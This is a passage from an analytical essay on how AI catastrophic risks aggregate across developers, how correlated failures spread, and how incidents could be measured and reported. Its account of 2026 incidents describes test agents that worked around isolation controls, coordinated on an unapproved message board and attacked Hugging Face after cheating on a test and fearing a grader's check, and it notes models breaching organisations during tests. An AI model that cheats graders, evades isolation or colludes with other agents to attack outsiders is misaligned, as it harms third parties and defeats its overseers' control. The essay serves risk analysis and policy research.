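These limits apply to each flight-hour or plant, so the total number of accidents can still rise as the industry grows. A limit on a shared catastrophe would need to cover all developers together. If society tolerated a total risk of 1 percent, three developers with independent risks could each have about 0.33 percent, and ten could each have about 0.1 percent. If all the risk came from one flaw they shared, each could have the full 1 percent. Regulators would need to know how the developers' risks combine before dividing the limit among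 them.

Developers often don't add up the dangers of even a single model. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies, in their safety policies, mostly judge each kind of risk separately and omit or barely explain how to reach an overall judgement. If a model posed five independent dangers, each with a 1 percent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be 4.9 percent, although each might be judged acceptable on its own.

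### When a rival drops its safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI announced version 2 in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this statement.

As conditions of using the clause, OpenAI promised to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's.

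Whether a developer can meet these conditions depends on how the dangers from different developers combine. Suppose that a rival releases a system with a 5 percent risk, and OpenAI responds by letting its own risk rise from 1 to 2 percent. If attackers always use the least protected model, the total stays at 5 percent. If each model could independently escape its developer's control, the total rises from 5.95 to 6.9 percent. That increase of 0.95 percentage points is almost as large as the 1 point that OpenAI's weaker safeguards would have added without the rival.

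The clause is therefore much easier to defend for misuse than for accidents. A terrorist who already has an unprotected model may gain little from a second one, but a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's own model less likely to escape.

The promise to stay more protective than the rival is valuable because it stops two developers from endlessly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Without it, they could end up equally reckless, like the players in Polborn's model. Even with it, a still more careless newcomer could give OpenAI a reason to relax again. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met most of the conditions, and outsiders could easily check only the public acknowledgement.

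The clause may not last. In May 2026 OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then it had found its Astra model might have reached a critical level of cyberattack ability, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

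### When nobody knows how much care is enough

If the least careful developer determines the danger, all developers have to reach a safe standard, and none knows exactly what it is. Economists in Vienna tested how 580 students, in groups of ten, behaved in a similar situation.

Each student had 20 tokens and chose how many to pay into a common pool. The first ten cost 10 cents each to give up, and the next ten cost 50 cents each. Every token in the pool earned each member of the group 5 cents. If the group missed a threshold, every member lost 15 euros.

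In the weakest-link groups, each member had to contribute enough tokens. In the summed groups, only the total counted, so members who gave more could make up for those who gave less. Some groups knew the threshold was 15 tokens each, or 150 in total. Others knew only that it was between 10 and 20 tokens each, or between 100 and 200 in total.

The students played once without communicating. They then joined new groups and played again after telling the other members how much they intended to pay. These pledges were not binding. The table gives the average probability of reaching the threshold:

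| | Weakest link | Summed contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Known threshold, no pledges | 30% | 30% |
| Known threshold, pledges | 90% | 60% |
| Uncertain threshold, no pledges | 2% | 37% |
| Uncertain threshold, pledges | 15% | 50% |

Uncertainty made the weakest-link groups much more likely to fail, even though their members paid in about as much on average. With pledges and a known threshold, 99 percent of the students in those groups paid at least 15 tokens. When the threshold was uncertain, 17 percent paid less than that, and 5 percent paid nothing. One such person was enough to make the whole group fail. Even when the students knew the threshold was between 14 and 16 tokens, the weakest-link groups had a 46 percent chance of success, compared with 74 percent for the summed groups.

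The difference between known and uncertain thresholds in the summed groups was too small to be statistically reliable. Earlier experiments had found that uncertainty greatly reduced success in such groups too, in one case from 80 to 7 percent. Trust may explain why the results differed from those of earlier experiments. The Vienna students mostly kept their pledges, while students in an earlier experiment paid only about half of what they had promised.

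Students with 15 euros at stake are a poor guide to how companies with billions at stake would behave. Developers can also watch each other over time, and there are fewer of them. If each member had a 5 percent chance of contributing nothing, a group of ten would have a 40 percent chance of including at least one who contributed nothing, compared with 14 percent for a group of three. Limiting the number of frontier developers might therefore make a common standard easier to reach, apart from its effect on the race.

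The experiment also suggests that developers would find it easier to meet a precise standard than to keep a vague promise to be careful. But the threshold the students knew was the true one. If developers agreed on a precise standard that was too low, they might all meet it and still leave the danger in place.

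## Whether the losses fall on everyone

A developer that meets every safety standard can still suffer from a rival's failure. How much it suffers, and whether the public suffers too, depends on how the loss spreads. An engineered virus could spread to every country. A fault in a popular model could stop work at thousands of companies on the same day. An accident at one developer could lead to distrust of all developers and new rules for them.

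| How the loss spreads | Who loses | How someone could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or economic damage without borders | Almost everyone | Hardly at all |
| Failure of a model that many organisations use | Its users and the people who depend on them | By keeping a different model ready |
| Lost trust or new rules after an accident | AI developers | By convincing customers and regulators that it is safer |

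The claim that everyone shares the risk is strongest for damage that spreads regardless of borders. If people can avoid a loss at a reasonable price, they can buy some of the protection themselves, which weakens the case for calling that protection a public good.

### Damage without borders

A virus that a terrorist designs with an AI model's help would infect people who have never used AI. It would also infect the staff, customers and investors of every AI company, including the careful ones. The models of racing between AI companies represent this kind of disaster when they assume that a catastrophe ends every firm's profits.

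A loss can be non-excludable even if some people lose more than others. In a pandemic, a rich country might get a vaccine months before a poor one, but neither could count on escaping the disease. Economic damage usually spreads less evenly. If a cyberattack stopped payments in a large economy, its trading partners would suffer too, though less than its own people.

Developers may also show less restraint when they bear a smaller share of the losses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms have no reason to slow down for a disaster that kills many people but leaves the AI industry in business. An AI company might even gain from a pandemic if data centres kept running and employers bought more AI to replace sick workers.

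### One fault in many places

If many companies build AI agents on the same model, one flaw can make all the agents fail together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, analyzes how this affects expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5 percent of months.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent causes ordinary losses of 2 a month. Each also has a 1 percent chance every month of a serious fault that costs 100. The average loss is then 3 per agent per month, whether the agents have separate faults or share one. The worst 5 percent of months look very different:

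| Number of agents | Loss per agent in the worst months, separate faults | Loss per agent in the worst months, one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 22 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 22 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 22 |
| Very many | 3 | 22 |

With separate faults, a large group of agents has roughly the same proportion of failures every month, so its worst months are close to the average. With a shared fault, 99 months in 100 pass without a serious failure, and in the remaining month every agent fails. The worst five months in 100 then consist of one month with a loss of 102 and four with a loss of 2, which average 22. Adding agents does not change this. The general formula for the floor is

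floor = (cost of the shared fault × its probability) / (share of cases counted as the worst) + ordinary loss

This floor on the loss per agent holds when the probability of the fault is no greater than the share of cases counted as the worst. The minimum total loss therefore grows with the number of agents. In the example, 100 agents lose 2,200 in an average bad month, and 10,000 agents lose 220,000. More use of the same model makes the bad months worse, but not more frequent.

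If half the agents move to a second model with its own 1 percent chance of a fault, serious failures become about twice as common and half as large, so the average loss over the worst 5 percent of months stays at 22. But the loss per agent in a typical serious failure falls from 102 to 52, which could matter a great deal if society can cope with losing half its agents but not all of them.

Monitoring detects irreversible harm too late to lower the floor. In the paper's model, the floor falls only if fewer agents share the flaw or something prevents the harmful action. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured how often the models behind real agents develop such flaws.

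A failure can also begin with one agent and spread. The paper models this as an epidemic, whose course depends on how many others each compromised agent compromises on average. If that average is below one, the outbreak dies out. At 1.5, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 58 percent of the agents. Dividing the agents into ten groups with no contact between them would limit an outbreak that starts in one group to 5.8 percent of the total, although an attacker could start one in every group.

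The paper finds a floor even when no two agents share a model, provided that agents copy one another more under stress, which it calls a conjecture. Suppose that each agent causes a loss of 2 in calm months, but in one month in 100 each adds nine tenths of the others' average loss to its own. The average loss rises to 20 in that month, and the worst 5 percent of months average 5.6. Early evidence is mildly reassuring, since an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) found that standard language models followed the crowd less than finance professionals had in the same test. However, no experiment has tested whether agents copy each other more under stress.

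These failures could be very large, but users can partly protect themselves by keeping a second model ready or retaining staff who can work without a model. Like a hospital securing its network, they will do too little if much of the loss would fall on others.

### Calmer markets and worse crashes

A shared failure can also affect people who don't use the model. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models a financial market in which some investors rely on AI. The AI systems share training data and designs, so they tend to make the same mistakes at the same time.

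If all the AI systems are too pessimistic about a company, the investors who use them sell together and the price falls. The lower price harms the company, for instance by raising what it pays to borrow. When the systems retrain on the new data, their pessimism looks justified, and they recommend selling again.

This loop multiplies extreme losses by 1 / (1 − r), where r is the loop's strength. That strength rises with the share of investors using AI, the similarity of their systems and the effect of prices on the real economy. Meng and Chen estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18 to 54 percent larger. Doubling r from 0.15 to 0.30 more than doubles the extra loss, from 18 to 43 percent. If prices had no effect on the real economy, r would be zero and the loop would not magnify losses, though shared mistakes would still make prices more volatile.

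In Meng and Chen's model, when nearly everyone uses similar AI, the market has lower overall volatility than when investors use different methods, but higher volatility in the extremes, so it can look safer as it becomes more dangerous. Under their chosen settings, the ratio of extreme to overall volatility is 1.32 with uniform AI use and about 1.0 with varied methods. With uniform use, a bank that estimated extreme volatility from the overall figure would have to raise its estimate by almost a third. The pattern follows from the model's structure, but the size of the ratio depends on the settings.

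Meng and Chen also look for signs of shared mistakes in the American holdings of 10,957 institutional investors from 2013 to 2024. If AI users make the same mistakes in good and bad times, differences between their returns should not grow in a crisis. Among AI users, the variance of those differences was 1.08 times as large under stress as in calm periods, which is not a statistically significant change. Among other investors, it was 1.41 times as large. This fits the model, but the data are quarterly and include few crises. Institutions that mention AI in their filings may also resemble each other for other reasons.

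A pensioner can lose savings in such a crash without ever having used AI, so the losses reach well beyond the people who caused it. But people who hold cash may lose little, and markets can recover, so the crash falls short of a catastrophe that nobody can escape. In this model, the investors who adopt AI impose the danger on others. Fund managers follow the crowd partly because they could lose their jobs for being wrong alone. Slowing the release of new AI models would not remove that pressure if everyone kept using the same old one.

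### Who the 2026 incidents harmed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also lists damage to one of OpenAI's research clusters and to an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud platform. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. When the company published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still checking whether the intruders had reached customer or partner data.

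Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board OpenAI had not approved, and that roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face.

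Anthropic disclosed a similar problem that month. Its models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the news agency Anadolu reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The immediate causes seem to differ, because OpenAI's models worked around controls meant to isolate them. But both companies were testing how well their models could hack, and in both cases the tests reached real organisations.

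None of these incidents began with a public release. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to a research model that it never intended to release, although agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. A rule that limited only releases would not have prevented an accident while testing an unreleased model.

The incidents also had particular victims. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for computing power worth $100 million to help build cyber defences. Hugging Face was seeking compensation from the company that had harmed it, much as Air Canada's customer had done. The harm was an externality, because the outsiders had not agreed to take part in a test. But most people lost nothing, so it was not a loss that nobody could escape.

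The attack could have spread much further, because many developers get models and software from Hugging Face. If the agents had tampered with a popular model, they could have harmed everyone who downloaded it. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it confirmed that its published software was clean. But it advised users to replace their access credentials as a precaution, so the attack made some work for them too.

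Hugging Face's defenders first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The defenders got around this shared failure because a different kind of model was available. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the company could run on its own computers.

### Why so many agents attacked at once

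Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, tries to explain why hundreds of agents joined the attack. A mean field game models many similar players who each respond to the state of the whole group. By the time of the attack, the agents could already produce correct answers by cheating. Many were still concerned that the program grading the test would check how they had obtained those answers, and they looked to Hugging Face for evidence that it would not.

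In Graber's model, attacking is worthwhile only if an agent thinks a check is likely enough. The threshold is

perceived risk of attacking / (perceived risk + what one attacker can achieve + what the group can achieve)

The last two terms measure how far attackers could change the record that the grader might check. If the perceived risk is 1, and one attacker can change the record by 1 and the group by 2, the threshold is 25 percent. If a larger group could change it by 4, the threshold would fall to about 17 percent. Below the threshold, no agent attacks, whatever its other characteristics.

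OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents had got their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores. But the agents reasonably believed that it would check, because the published description of the test said so. Hundreds of copies of a few models had access to the same description and the same message board. According to Graber, more than 90 percent of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack eventually joined it.

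Graber concludes that a series of discoveries, shared on the board, made attacking seem worthwhile to many agents at about the same time. This is closer to the shared fault in the Federal Reserve paper than to 700 separate failures. The model does not explain the dozen or so agents that made the discoveries, and without those agents the others might never have attacked. Graber also refined the model to fit the record of one incident, so it needs testing on other cases.

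### When one company's accident costs its rivals

An accident that does little physical damage can still hurt the whole industry, as in the earlier comparison with Three Mile Island. Careful companies could lose customers' trust and face the same new rules as careless ones.

A careful company can sometimes gain from a competitor's accident. Suppose an accident at one developer leads to rules that reduce each rival's profit by 20. A rival that makes 15 in profit from customers who leave the first company loses 5 overall, while one that makes 30 gains 10. The loss is widely shared only if customers and regulators can't tell the companies apart, or don't try to.

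Some evidence suggests that American regulators treat the companies as a group. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that an official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. But Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure cannot have caused it. An investigation also costs a company much less than a ban or a collapse in sales. Developers can therefore face scrutiny together, but this case does not show that one developer's accident caused large losses for the rest.

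Such commercial losses might still influence developers more than the fear of catastrophe. If a company sees a 10 percent annual chance of a scandal that would lose it 20 units of money, its expected annual loss is 2 units. A 0.1 percent annual chance of a catastrophe that would lose it 1,000 units adds an expected loss of 1 unit. Fear of scandal could make the company test more carefully, but it could also give it a reason to hide an accident, since the scandal begins only when people find out.

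### Whether sharing the loss changes behaviour

Besides who would lose, it matters for the public-good argument whether sharing a loss changes how developers behave. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that can test this. Two developers race for a large prize over multiple rounds. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves more slowly, while an unsafe one risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Developers copy strategies that earn more than their own, so the most profitable behaviour tends to spread.

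In the basic version, a disaster harms only unsafe developers. In an extension, a safe developer also loses a fraction of its earnings when its unsafe rival has a disaster. The fraction ranges from zero, when only the unsafe developer loses, to one, when the loss is fully shared.

The following figures come from the model's formulas and one of its standard settings. The prize is 10,000, the race lasts 100 rounds at the safe speed, and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. Each round, the market is worth 4 and safety costs 1. Unsafe work carries a 60 percent risk of disaster, and here nobody checks for it. The table shows one developer's average earnings per round:

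| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe, personal loss | Rival is unsafe, fully shared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Developer is unsafe | 61 | 31 | 31 |

Each developer would earn 51 if both were safe and 31 if both were unsafe, but each earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does. Sharing the loss changes only one payoff, from 0.6 to 0.24. The change is small because a safe developer that has lost the prize earns almost nothing even without the shared loss.

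Han and colleagues therefore find that sharing the loss makes hardly any difference in short races. At this speed advantage, developers are collectively better off acting safely whenever the risk of disaster is above 33 percent. But safe behaviour tends to spread only when the risk is above 78 percent, whether the loss is personal or shared. With five developers, the 78 percent threshold rises to 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer that wins the prize.

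In a very long race, the prize matters little compared with everyday earnings, and sharing the loss slightly increases unsafe behaviour. With the same market value, safety cost and speed, and still no checks, always being safe is favoured over always being unsafe when the risk of disaster is above 64 percent if the loss is personal, or above 74 percent if it is fully shared. For developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move, the threshold rises from 25 to 50 percent. Caution is less worthwhile when a rival's disaster can take away a careful developer's earnings.

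Han and colleagues say that this extra risk-taking can improve social welfare, but they use "social welfare" to mean the average earnings of the developers in the race, which leave out any harm to the public.

The extension makes caution less rewarding but leaves an unsafe developer's earnings unchanged. It also limits a safe developer's loss to what it has earned in the race. A real catastrophe could destroy everything the developer owned, far more than the 0.36 per round it loses in the table when the loss is shared. Even then, as with Tan's players, the size of the loss would matter only if the developer's own caution made the catastrophe less likely.

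## How to test whether severe incidents depend on total deployment

In all the models of racing and restraint, the risk of disaster is an assumed value. To find out whether the real risk grows with the total use of AI, researchers would have to count severe incidents and compare the count with total use. They might call an incident severe if it kills someone or does more than $10 million of damage.

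The statement that severe incidents depend on total deployment could mean four things:

1. Incidents rise in proportion to use. Twice as much use brings twice as many incidents, so each hour of use is as dangerous as before.
2. Incidents rise faster than use, perhaps because AI agents increasingly deal with one another and pass on mistakes.
3. One developer's incidents rise when other developers' deployment grows, even if its own stays the same. Attackers might, for example, use one company's model to find ways of tricking another's.
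4. Incidents become larger. Most still do modest damage, but a growing share are enormous, which statisticians call a heavier tail.

More than one of these can be true. If incidents rise in proportion to use, making each hour of use half as dangerous offsets a doubling of use, but if they rise faster than that, incidents still increase.

### Who causes the danger and who bears it

One developer's deployment can create an externality without raising another's incidents, though such a rise would look like proof of one. In the five-developer example, no developer makes another's models less safe, but each unit any of them deploys adds to the danger that all five and the public face.

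One company's release can also lead to more incidents at another company without causing a shared catastrophe. For example, attackers might learn from one company's chatbot how to trick another's, but the second company's customers might lose only an hour's work in each incident.

Researchers have to measure who bears the losses separately from what causes them. For each incident, they would need to estimate how much of the loss fell on the developer, its customers, other developers and people with no connection to any of them.

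### A model of the number of incidents

A standard way to separate the possible causes is to model each developer's incidents in each period:

log(expected incidents) = a + b × log(own use) + c × log(others' use) + d × capability + e × log(reporting effort)

The constant a is the developer's own starting level. Because of the logarithms, doubling a developer's use multiplies its expected incidents by 2 to the power b.

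| Coefficient | What it would show |
|---|---|
| b, own use | At 1, incidents rise in proportion to use. Above 1, they rise faster. Below 1, each hour of use becomes safer as use grows. |
| c, others' use | Above 0, rivals' deployment adds to a developer's incidents. Below 0, it protects the developer, perhaps by helping defenders. |
| d, capability | Above 0, stronger models cause more incidents at the same level of use. |
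| e, reporting effort | At 1, twice the effort finds twice as many incidents. At 0, extra effort finds nothing new. |

The data have to cover each developer separately. If b is 1, c is 0.3 and every developer doubles its use, incidents rise by a factor of about 2.5. A researcher with only industry totals would see incidents growing faster than use, but couldn't tell whether the developers' own use or their effect on each other was responsible.

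Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, fit a similar model to incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings and videos). Their model allows for incidents that come in bursts, as AI incidents often do when one flaw causes many failures. But they include use as an "offset", which fixes b at 1. This is the usual way to turn a count into a rate, and it assumes that incidents grow in proportion to use, so the model can't test whether they do.

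### A model of their size

To study extreme losses, statisticians often set a threshold, u, and look only at the losses above it. The generalized Pareto distribution gives the probability that such a loss exceeds the threshold by more than y:

P(loss > u + y, given that loss > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ is the scale of the losses and ξ is the tail parameter. A larger ξ means that very large losses are more common. To test whether the tail grows heavier with deployment, a researcher could let ξ vary:

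ξ = ξ₀ + ξ₁ × log(total use)

If ξ₁ is above zero, extreme losses make up a growing share of incidents as use grows. The following figures use a threshold of $10 million and a scale of $10 million:

| Tail parameter | Median loss | Incidents that cost more than $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $18 million | 1 in 2,550 |
| 0.7 | $19 million | 1 in 435 |
| 1 | $20 million | 1 in 100 |

If ξ rises from 0.5 to 1, the typical incident hardly changes, but billion-dollar losses become 25 times as common. A company could handle hundreds of incidents without noticing the difference. By the usual approximation for the error in ξ, a researcher would need nearly 200 incidents from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

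### How little rare events reveal

Suppose four severe incidents happen in a typical year, and the rate then doubles. If a researcher compares equal periods before and after the change, two-thirds of the incidents will on average fall in the second period, compared with half if the rate had stayed the same. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubling, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the researcher needs about 68 incidents, 23 from the first period and 45 from the second. At four a year, the first 23 take nearly six years to collect. The second period has to be just as long, so the test takes more than eleven years.

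That only shows that incidents have doubled. If use doubled too, the researcher would still want to know whether incidents were growing faster than use. If b were 1.5 instead of 1, incidents would increase by a factor of 2.8 instead of 2, and telling these two increases apart takes more than 300 incidents. At the same starting rate, each period would have to last about 21 years.

Testing this for catastrophes is even harder, because none are on record. If catastrophes happened at a constant rate, the four years without one since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year, at the 95 percent confidence level. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 67 percent at a rate of 10 percent a year, and 96 percent at a rate of 1 percent. Someone who began by thinking these two rates equally likely should now put the odds at about 59 to 41 in favour of the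 lower one, so the four years are some evidence of safety but resolve little of the disagreement.

### Counting near misses

Near misses are much more common than disasters, so counting them would give an answer sooner. If there were 100 near misses for every severe incident, the first 23 near misses would occur within three weeks, while the first 23 severe incidents would take six years. Other industries already use near misses. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites international aviation rules, under which investigators examine near misses without assigning blame, and banking rules that treat near misses as information about risk.

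Anthropic has produced one of the few AI incident figures with a denominator. After the Hugging Face attack, it reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found the three breaches it disclosed in July 2026, Hardwareluxx reported in *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. That is about one incident in 47,000 runs, but with only three incidents, the true rate could plausibly be from one in 226,000 to one in 16,000. This range assumes the runs were independent, which they probably weren't, since one setup mistake can affect many runs.

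A rate like this says something about catastrophes only if there is an argument connecting the two:

catastrophes per year = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

If near misses double from 400 to 800 a year while the chance that each becomes a catastrophe falls from one in 10,000 to one in 40,000, the expected number of catastrophes drops from 0.04 to 0.02 a year. Someone who used the number of near misses to track catastrophic risk would wrongly conclude that the risk had risen.

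An investigator could estimate the chance of disaster by working out which safeguards failed in each case and which held. Suppose an agent gets out of its test environment, and three more safeguards stand between it and a disaster. If each fails one time in ten for separate reasons, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000, but if one flaw would defeat all three, the chance is one in ten. This is much harder to do for biological weapons. A chatbot's answer to a dangerous question is a near miss only if the person asking could have carried out the rest of the plan, and the developer usually can't find that out.

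### What the public databases can support

The AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection built mainly on news stories, held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Abraham and colleagues compared its record of self-driving car accidents with a much better source, the reports California requires from companies that test self-driving cars on public roads. These companies must report every collision within ten days and the miles their cars drove each year.

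The monthly counts in the two records are only weakly correlated, at 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months into six phases, borrowed from how health agencies track epidemics: no known cases, rare cases, rapid expansion, a steady problem without effective controls, a steady problem under control, and rare cases under control. The two records put a month in the same phase 15 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent by chance.

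The number of incidents in the database stayed about the same from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million reported miles declined. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growth in driving, not worsening safety, accounts for the incidents. But a decline this large would appear by chance about 27 percent of the time if the rate had not changed, so the data do not establish that the cars became safer.

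They conclude that a statistical model can't identify the phase from the database alone, and that experts should decide with the model's help. In their demonstration, an expert reading of the news reports picked out Waymo's first recorded accident in California, Cruise's arrival there and its withdrawal. This reading rested on the assumption that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, and that the number of accidents therefore depends mainly on miles driven. That may be true of cars, but it takes for granted that accidents grow in proportion to use.

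For most AI systems, nobody publishes a measure of use comparable to miles driven. Researchers call this exposure, meaning the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred. Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure for deepfakes from the number of people who had marked eight deepfake programs as favourites on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. After they adjusted for exposure and for public interest in the subject, the danger appeared to jump in March 2022, a year before the number of incidents surged. The result remained after several changes to the settings of the analysis. However, GitHub favourites measure interest in a program rather than how many fake videos people make with it.

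*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) ranks estimates of harm and exposure by the strength of the evidence, from direct measurements to combinations of partial sources to expert estimates. It recommends giving no estimate if the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100. It then compares the trends in use and harm per use, and calls a problem "escalating" if both are growing and "mitigating" if use is growing while harm per use falls. By that rule, the fall in incidents per use reported in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* would count as mitigating, even though the number of incidents almost quadrupled.

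Even rough estimates of this kind need better data than they seem to. A trend in harm per use depends on four numbers: the amounts of harm and use in each of two years. If each number is known only to within a factor of two and the errors are independent, the trend is known only to within a factor of four. An apparent doubling could then be anything from a halving to an eightfold increase.

The apparent trend also depends on what counts as one incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. But the estimated number of conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries described whole groups of users. One of those entries drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. A single company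 disclosure can therefore change the trend more than years of individual cases.

They also examined the OECD's monitor, which automatically gathers news reports and includes dangers that have not yet harmed anyone. Both collections give too much weight to dramatic events reported in English and too little to slow or widespread harm.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of incidents, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses involving AI agents that became public between 2022 and September 2026. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action itself, 24 percent involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this is not a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. The percentage depends mostly on where the records come from. Across all 487 records, only 5 of the 285 that researchers disclosed as weaknesses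 or demonstrations involved harm, compared with 179 of the 202 that came from real attacks or spontaneous failures.

The same problem affects what looks like the registry's most alarming result. Harm occurred in 8 percent of the records about assistants and 54 percent of those about fully autonomous agents. But researchers had found many of the assistants' weaknesses before anyone exploited them, while far more of the records about autonomous agents came from things that had already gone wrong, so the difference doesn't by itself show that autonomy is dangerous.

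The registry is more useful for finding what safety tests leave out. It contains 92 failures in which nobody attacked the agent. InjecAgent, a common test, includes none like these because all 1,054 of its cases involve an attacker.

### What companies now have to report

Compulsory reports could eventually provide the kind of data on AI models that California's collision reports provide on self-driving cars. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in immediate danger of death or serious injury. Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their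 models internally.

The definition leaves out most of what a researcher would want to count. Gomez and colleagues note that the theft of a model counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. However, developers have to report a model that deceives them to get around safety controls, even if nobody is hurt. The law also treats each incident separately, so if a single flaw causes a thousand small failures, none of them may be serious enough to report. European banks, by contrast, have to report computer failures that share a cause as one incident.

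California may soon ask developers to report more. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on how to include loss-of-control incidents like that summer's hackings, Jefferson Public Radio reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations published on 18 November include wider incident reporting, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). OpenAI has proposed that the law also require developers to watch for serious incidents during training and testing, Engadget reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would cover the period when the Hugging Face attack happened.

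The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information by the end of that month, including questions about how developers monitor their models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

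Incident reporting has been patchy. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about its agents' use of DseWiki, a German website for programmers (ABC Color, *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, 2026). Four outside researchers had counted 14,666 edits there by 3,103 agents. But a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The same article adds that the law is unclear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

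It is also unclear whether the Act covers accidents in testing. Hardwareluxx reports that the Act generally exempts tests before a model goes on the market, though a Commission official argued that it could apply if a model escapes and affects the European market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

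These reports can help regulators investigate a particular case, but outsiders can't yet use them to calculate a rate. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither the European nor the Californian rules require public disclosure of the reports. Turning a count into a rate would also require figures on use. A wider definition would increase the number of incidents counted as soon as it took effect, so regulators would have to keep counting under the old definition for a while to see whether the danger had changed.

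### Reporting, capability and blame

As AI becomes more common, more people know how to recognise an AI incident and where to report it. Suppose use triples and severe incidents also triple, from 10 to 30. If people report 20 percent of incidents at first and 40 percent later, the recorded number rises from 2 to 12. A researcher who ignored the change in reporting would put b at 1.6 and conclude that incidents were growing much faster than use. If the reported share fell from 40 to 20 percent, the recorded number would rise only from 4 to 6, and b would appear to be about 0.4. Auditing a random sample of use in the same way every year would help more than collecting more news stories.

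Capability is harder to separate from use, because developers release stronger models at the same time as people use AI more. If the correlation between the two were 0.95, a researcher would need roughly ten times as many incidents to estimate either effect as precisely as if capability and use were uncorrelated. The best evidence would come from cases where only one of them changed. A researcher could estimate the effect of use from an old model that suddenly became popular, and the effect of capability from a stronger model that replaced an old one for the same customers and tasks. The estimate for capability might still be biased, because people might trust the stronger model with more dangerous work.

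Investigators can also find it hard to tell which developer's model caused an incident, or whether AI caused it at all. A criminal might plan an attack with one company's chatbot, write the software with another's and find the victim with an open-weight model. If investigators blamed only the last model used, they could attribute the danger from one company's model to another's. Gomez and colleagues found that in cases of psychological harm, investigators often can't tell whether a particular conversation caused the harm, even when a pattern is visible across many users.

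Incidents can also affect use. Cruise left the market after a serious accident in 2023. If developers reduce deployment whenever their incidents rise, low use follows dangerous periods, and a simple comparison of use and incidents makes use look safer than it is.

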